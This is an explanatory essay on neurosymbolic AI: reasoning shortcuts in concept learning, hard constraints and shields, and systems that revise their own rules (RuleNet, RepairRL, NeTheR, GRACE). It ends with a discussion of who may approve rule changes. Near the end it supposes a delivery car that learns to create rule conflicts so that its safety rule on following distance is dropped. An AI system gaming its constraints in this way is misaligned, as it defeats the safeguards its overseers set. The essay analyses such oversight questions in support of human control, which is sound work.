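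Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, make the labelled images affect how the network treats the others. The network turns each image into a list of numbers. Averaging these lists over the few labelled examples of a concept gives the concept's prototype. For a new image with numbers z, the probability of concept c among its alternatives is

p(c) = exp(−‖z − m_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − m_k‖²)

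where m_c is the prototype of c, ‖z − m_c‖² is the squared distance to it, and the sum runs over all the alternatives k. If a scene has a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for "red light" and 3 from the one for "no red light", the probability of a red light is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. During training, the network has to satisfy the rules by moving images nearer to some prototypes and further from others. An image that looks like a labelled pedestrian starts close to that prototype, so calling it a red light would require a large move.

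With one labelled example per concept, the average F1 score for recognising concepts rose from 4 to 96 per cent on a digit-arithmetic task and from 25 to 94 per cent on a visual-logic task. Both comparisons used DeepProbLog, a system that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic. A concept needs no labelled example if at least two of its alternatives have one. The method then places the missing prototype at random near the average of the known ones.

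Andolfi and Giunchiglia's mathematical analysis of the remaining shortcuts assumes that the images of each concept form a separate cluster. Images of digits do this much more readily than street scenes, where a red light and a pedestrian often appear together. Andolfi and Giunchiglia report better concepts on BDD-OIA too, but according to Marconato and colleagues, neither prototypes nor ordinary concept labels prevent every shortcut on that dataset.

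### Extra tasks and extra rules

Another remedy is to train the network on a second task in which the confused concepts lead to different answers. If the driving network also trains on emergencies, swapping red lights and pedestrians produces wrong actions and raises the loss. Assuming the network maps scenes to concepts the same way in both tasks, only 4 of the 27 mappings remain. In all four, it detects a pedestrian exactly when there is one. It can still be wrong about the light when a pedestrian is present, but the light doesn't affect the correct action in either task then. The drawback is having to collect correct actions for emergencies, which are rare.

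The second task has to rule out the wrong readings that the first allows. Marconato and colleagues discuss a network that learns digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Also training it to predict whether the first digit is larger than the second rules out some wrong readings, but it can still read the digits as 3 + 6 and 4 + 1. If it is trained to predict the product instead, it can still swap 4 with 5 and 2 with 3, because the order of the digits changes neither the sum nor the product. Marconato and colleagues are therefore not quite right to say that the product leaves only the correct reading. The sum, product and comparison together determine all four digits.

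An engineer can also add a rule without collecting new answers. Marconato and colleagues suggest the rule that red and green lights cannot both be on. If the network recognises green lights correctly, it can no longer report a pedestrian at a green light as a red light. It could still report a red light as a pedestrian, which would make an ambulance wait unnecessarily but not endanger anyone on the crossing. Adding a rule takes little work, but the rule must be true and treat the two concepts differently. For a task like addition, no such rule may exist, since changing the rules of arithmetic would change the task.

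The network's structure can remove shortcuts too. If the task is to tell whether two binary digits differ, 16 mappings from the true digits to the predicted digits always give the right answer. If the same network reads each digit separately from its own image, only the correct mapping and the one that swaps 0 and 1 remain. This structure is harder to apply to a camera image, which doesn't divide neatly into one picture per object.

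When these remedies are impractical, training several networks and comparing their propositions can still reveal signs of a shortcut. If the rules and data permit only one mapping, all networks that fit them perfectly must assign the same propositions to the same inputs. So if the networks produce the same actions but differ on which inputs are "red", this suggests that the training data don't determine what "red" means. Matching propositions don't rule out a shortcut, because all the networks may have learned the same one.

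### What a shortcut does to a hard constraint

Let c(x) be the propositions that the network reports for a scene x, g(x) the true facts, and y(x) the action. An output layer that enforces a rule K guarantees that

K(c(x), y(x)) holds for every x

but people wanted

K(g(x), y(x)) to hold for every x.

Suppose K is the rule "if pedestrian, then stop" in the earlier example of the ambulance that swaps pedestrians and red lights. When a pedestrian steps out at a green light, c(x) contains "red light" and "no pedestrian". Driving on satisfies K, so the layer corrects nothing. K holds in all four scenes of the emergency, but the intended property fails in this one.

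A network can disable a hard constraint by never asserting its premise. Suppose a car has the rule "if the road is icy, drive slowly", and no training image has a label for ice. If the network learns never to report ice, the layer enforces the rule on every journey but never slows the car. A log of rule violations would be empty, as it would in the ambulance case.

Formal proofs have the same weakness. Marconato and colleagues point out that verification tools often take the meaning of a proposition from a trained network. A solver can then prove that the vehicle always stops when "pedestrian" is true, and the proof will be valid regardless of what the network classifies as a pedestrian. Likewise, even with a perfect model of the environment, a shield will choose the wrong actions if its initial description of the road is wrong.

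The layer's guarantee is still useful, because the intended property can fail only in scenes where c(x) and g(x) differ on a proposition in the rule. The share of such scenes is therefore an upper limit on the share of failures. Measuring that share requires images with labelled propositions, but a test needs far fewer of them than training would. If the network reports the pedestrian in all of 300 randomly chosen scenes that contain one, we can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about 1 per cent of pedestrians in similar scenes. For the ambulance, the chosen scenes would have to include pedestrians at green lights, because a network that swaps the two concepts still reports a pedestrian whenever the light is red.

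## Changing the rules while the system runs

Even a correct, well-grounded rule can become outdated. A system that learns from experience can replace it, as WALL-E 2.0 does in a game. But if the rules also limit what the system may do, learning can change those limits. For example, a car that has many false alarms about pedestrians might learn to shorten "stop if red or pedestrian" to "stop if red". A shield that enforced the shorter rule perfectly would then not stop the car for a pedestrian unless the light was red.

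### Repeated extraction and injection

*Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing* (McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky, 1991) describes RuleNet, a network that alternates between learning from examples and extracting rules. It learns to turn one string of four letters into another. A typical rule is "if the first letter is in category W and the third is in category Y, swap the first two letters, write 'a' in third place and copy the fourth". RuleNet has to learn both the rules and the categories from the examples.

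Training starts with room for one rule. After 500 to 5,000 passes through the examples, the procedure replaces the learned weights for conditions and actions with the nearest weights that correspond exactly to a rule. This step both extracts the rule and injects it. The procedure then adds room for another rule and resumes training, repeating the cycle until the rules cover every example.

McMillan and colleagues tested RuleNet on 14 training sets, each generated from two to eight rules. When RuleNet found rules that covered all the examples, they were almost always the original ones, and otherwise equivalent to them. On four of the sets, RuleNet trained on about 5 per cent of the possible strings and got all the rest right, while two networks without explicit rules got between 7 and 35 per cent right. These problems suited RuleNet because exact rules had produced every example. It was harder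 to identify roles in ordinary sentences, such as whether "the rock" in "the rock broke the window" is the instrument. Six learned rules covered 97 per cent of the training sentences but handled only 84 per cent of 1,307 new ones correctly.

In the run that McMillan and colleagues describe in detail, RuleNet had two rules after 8,000 passes. One matched none of the original rules, and one of RuleNet's categories lacked a letter. RuleNet had corrected both faults by 20,000 passes because each round of training returned to the same examples. *Extraction, Insertion and Refinement of Symbolic Rules* (1993) likewise reports that training can preserve correct inserted rules and repair incorrect ones. However, the paper counts a rule as incorrect if it conflicts with the training data, so training can also override a good rule, as it can in KBANN.

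Errors can accumulate if each round learns only from the previous round's rules. As an illustration, suppose every round has a fidelity of 98 per cent, and the errors are independent and never corrected. After five rounds, the share of cases in which the system still gives its original answer is

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

or about 90 per cent, and after 34 rounds it is about half. These are not measurements of RuleNet. If the errors always affected the same cases, the share would stay at 98 per cent. The average also hides which answers changed. If icy roads make up 1 per cent of scenes, a single round with 98 per cent fidelity could lose the rule about ice completely.

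### When a shield's assumptions fail

*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* presents RepairRL, a system that rewrites a shield's specification when the environment stops behaving as the engineer assumed. GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", is a restricted form of temporal logic. It is expressive enough for many controllers, and software can compute a shield from it much faster than from temporal logic in general. A GR(1) specification has the form

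(θₑ ∧ G ρₑ ∧ GF Jₑ) → (θₛ ∧ G ρₛ ∧ GF Jₛ)

The left side contains the assumptions about the environment, and the right side contains the guarantees the system must provide. On each side, θ describes the start, ρ describes what may happen from one step to the next, and J describes something that must keep happening. F means "eventually", so GF J means that J happens infinitely often. Each side can have several J conditions.

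The shield's specification says that if the assumptions about the environment hold, the system behaves as required. Once the environment breaks an assumption, the system satisfies this specification whatever it does, so the shield no longer guarantees anything.

The paper's main example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water gets high, or the mine floods. It must stay off after a sensor detects methane, because running it could cause an explosion. The engineer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the rules require the pump to be both on and off at the next step, so the shield has no permitted action.

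### How the repair works

A program called the environment checker compares each step with the assumptions. When it finds a violation, it pauses the agent's normal operation and starts the repair. The repair uses inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples, in this case the sequence of events that broke the assumption.

The learner first weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened. In the mine, it can simply delete the assumption about water and methane. A second program then checks whether the guarantees are still realizable, meaning that some strategy can keep them in every environment that satisfies the new assumptions. If so, the guarantees stay as they are. Otherwise, the program produces a counter-strategy, which shows how the environment could force a violation, and the learner weakens the guarantees to remove that problem. This may take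 several rounds. The repaired pumping rule is

G((high water ∧ ¬methane) → X pump)

or "always, if the water is high and there is no methane, run the pump at the next step". The system then computes a new shield and the agent continues, without waiting for a person to approve the change.

According to the paper's theorem, the new assumptions fit the observed events, the new specification is realizable, and neither the assumptions nor the guarantees are stricter than before. The search tries smaller changes first, so it should not discard a guarantee when a milder change is enough.

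None of these conditions determines which guarantee to give up. The learner could have kept the pumping rule and weakened the methane rule to "if there is methane and the water is not high, keep the pump off". That specification is also realizable and no stricter than the original, but it allows the pump to run when methane is present. The researchers chose the other repair because they assumed that an explosion is the greater danger, which is sensible but does not follow from the logic.

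Some assumptions are also impossible to check while the system runs. The researchers added a guarantee that high water always clears eventually, which the system can meet only if methane keeps disappearing for at least two steps at a time. However long the methane has lasted, it could still clear later, so no finite record violates this assumption and the checker can only issue a warning.

### Results in the mine and in Seaquest

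The agents trained in a mine where the original assumption held, then were tested in one where high water and methane could occur together. Success means following the repaired rules. The reward penalizes pumping and high water, so a less negative value is better.

| Controller | Success in training | Success in the changed mine | Reward in the changed mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original rules | 100% | 0% | −821 |
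| Fixed controller, repaired rules | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learner without a shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| Learner with a fixed shield for both original rules | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Learner with the adaptive shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |

The adaptive shield followed the rules perfectly and reduced reward only slightly compared with the fixed shield. Two learners trained with constraints and no shield also did well in training but succeeded only 1 per cent of the time in the changed mine. No learner in the comparison had a shield with the repaired rules from the start, so the results do not show how much online repair improves on getting the rules right beforehand.

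The second test, on the Atari game Seaquest, does include that comparison. The specification assumes that a submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step underwater, but in the test, consumption doubled once 48 units were left. The repaired specification used the faster rate, kept the rule that oxygen must never run out, and dropped some goals of reaching divers, two of them in the example printed in the paper.

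The fixed shields almost always let the oxygen run out, while the adaptive shield and a shield that had the repaired rules from the start never did. The latter two had average rewards of 59 and 76, respectively, but the uncertainty is too large to establish a difference. The test measured success only by oxygen, so deleting rescue goals could not lower the score.

The timing also made a safe repair possible. In the specification, the submarine rises 4 units per step from a maximum depth of 92, so it can always surface within 23 steps. At the doubled rate, surfacing uses at most 46 units of oxygen, and 48 remained.

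### Revising rules from data

RepairRL changes its rules after a single event that contradicts an assumption. NeTheR, which Bocklandt, Derkinderen and colleagues (2026), in *Propositional Theory Revision through Neural Concept Invention*, introduce, instead revises a rule to classify a whole dataset better. In their example, an expert wants to find photographs of birds or fish taken by Alice or Bob, except that Alice's animals must not be able to fly. The expert's first attempt is

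(Alice ∨ Bob) ∧ (hollow bones ∨ gills)

This misses penguins, which lack hollow bones, and ignores the exception for Alice. NeTheR can delete a condition, add one based on the recorded facts, or add a "neural concept", a small network that learns a new proposition from the images. For example, the network may learn to recognise wings, although nobody specifies what it should detect.

Training a network for every possible edit would take too long, so NeTheR first calculates the best and worst results each edit could give. In a worked example with ten photographs, the original rule has an F1 score of 0.55. Adding a neural concept at one point would give between 0.50 and 0.86, while adding an ordinary condition would certainly give 0.77. If the expected score for the network is halfway between its limits, at 0.68, NeTheR adds the ordinary condition. If earlier networks scored four fifths of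 the way from their lower to their upper limits, the expected score is 0.79 and NeTheR tries the network.

NeTheR keeps an edit only if it improves the F1 score on a validation set, and stops after a fixed number of edits. An engineer can mark parts of the rule as unchangeable. Bocklandt and colleagues tested NeTheR on nine datasets. When the starting rules were damaged copies of the correct ones, the average F1 score rose by 0.07 to 0.15 on every dataset. When the starting rules were decision trees learned from data, it rose on all six image datasets but fell on the three music and time series datasets.

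The validation check failed to prevent harmful edits on those three datasets. When NeTheR started from damaged rules, the neural concepts it accepted raised the F1 score by 0.15 on validation data but lowered it by 0.09 on test data. When it started from decision trees, the changes were +0.12 and −0.04. Bocklandt and colleagues suggest that networks trained from scratch are less reliable here than the image networks, which had already learned from other pictures. Edits that used only the recorded facts gave small average gains on both validation and test data.

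Limiting the number of edits does not limit their consequences. A single edit can shorten "stop if red or pedestrian" to "stop if red", which removes the requirement to stop for pedestrians. In the experiments with damaged rules, Bocklandt and colleagues also set the limit to the number of changes they had made to damage each rule, which an engineer would not normally know.

### An adviser who gives reasons

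Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose that rule changes come from an outside adviser instead of the learner's own data. The adviser, who could be a user or a committee of experts, comments on individual cases and gives reasons. In GRACE, a "moral module" decides which types of action, such as "report the risk", are permitted. A decision-making module, which contains the original AI agent, chooses a specific action. A separate guard checks whether that action belongs to a permitted type and blocks it if it does not.

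In the paper's example, the moral module of an AI therapist starts with two reasons for action, which are to protect private data and to follow a patient's explicit wishes. Wishes take priority. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Their location is private, so the module permits only protecting it, and the therapist does nothing. The adviser objects that the therapist should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The module adds reporting foreseeable harm as a new reason and ranks it above privacy.

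Now suppose the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. The adviser has not ranked foreseeable harm against the patient's wishes, so the moral module permits either reporting the risk or following the wish. The decision-making module then chooses between them, perhaps partly according to its own therapeutic goals. Correcting one case can therefore leave a very similar one for the learner to decide. If the agent decides to report the risk by telephone, the guard can block the call if the number does not belong to an emergency service.

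Most of GRACE's claims are about its architecture. Because its modules are separate, people can inspect and change the reasons without retraining the agent, and the agent cannot rewrite them. Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with the therapy example but do not measure it. They cite two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, as evidence that the approach is feasible, but give no results from them. They plan to evaluate how much performance is lost, how reliable the constraints are, and how well the system takes advice from real people. It is also unclear how strong the guard's guarantee is, because the check that an action belongs to a permitted type may be only probabilistic.

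### Who may change a rule

The mine experiment is a good argument against keeping every rule fixed. The fixed shield suited the conditions its designers expected, but failed when methane and high water occurred together. Waiting for a committee to approve a repair could also be dangerous, because the water would keep rising.

People can settle part of the question in advance by choosing a core of rules that no repair may weaken. If the methane rule is in the core, the learner can weaken only the pumping rule, which is the repair the researchers wanted. In Seaquest, the core would contain the oxygen rule and leave the rescue goals open to change. As far as the published results show, a fixed core would have had no downside in either experiment, and in the mine it would have ruled out the repair that risks an explosion. The core also has to cover the definitions of its propositions, because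 a rule to stop for pedestrians gives little protection if the system may redefine "pedestrian".

For changes outside the core, it seems reasonable to treat assumptions and guarantees differently. Weakening an assumption makes the shield handle more possibilities, so software could do it automatically if the guarantees remain realizable. Weakening a guarantee gives up some protection or goal, so a person could approve such changes beforehand for foreseeable emergencies and review any others before they become permanent. The repair algorithm has no step that restores a guarantee when conditions return to normal, so an emergency change should have an expiry date.

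Outside approval matters most when the learner can influence the events that trigger a repair. Suppose a delivery car earns reward for speed, and the system drops the rule on minimum following distance whenever it conflicts with another rule. The car could learn to create such conflicts. RepairRL's experiments do not test this risk, because the agent cannot produce methane or change how fast oxygen runs out.

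An approver also has to understand the proposed change. RepairRL lists the formulas it removed, which a trained engineer can read. NeTheR shows where it put a neural concept, but someone would have to test the network to find out what the concept detects. Mileo wants domain experts to add, remove and modify conditions, and to resolve conflicts between rules, which seems right for a medical system. None of these papers measures how well people judge such changes, or how often they would approve a harmful one.

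Even a well-chosen core can become impossible to satisfy. Seaquest's original shield would let the submarine be at full depth with 24 units of oxygen, because surfacing should take 23. If consumption doubled at that moment, the oxygen would run out after 12 steps, and no change to the specification could prevent it. RepairRL could make the specification realizable again only by weakening the oxygen rule. If that rule were in a fixed core, the repair would fail, so the engineer also needs to choose a fallback action in advance, such as rising as fast as possible.
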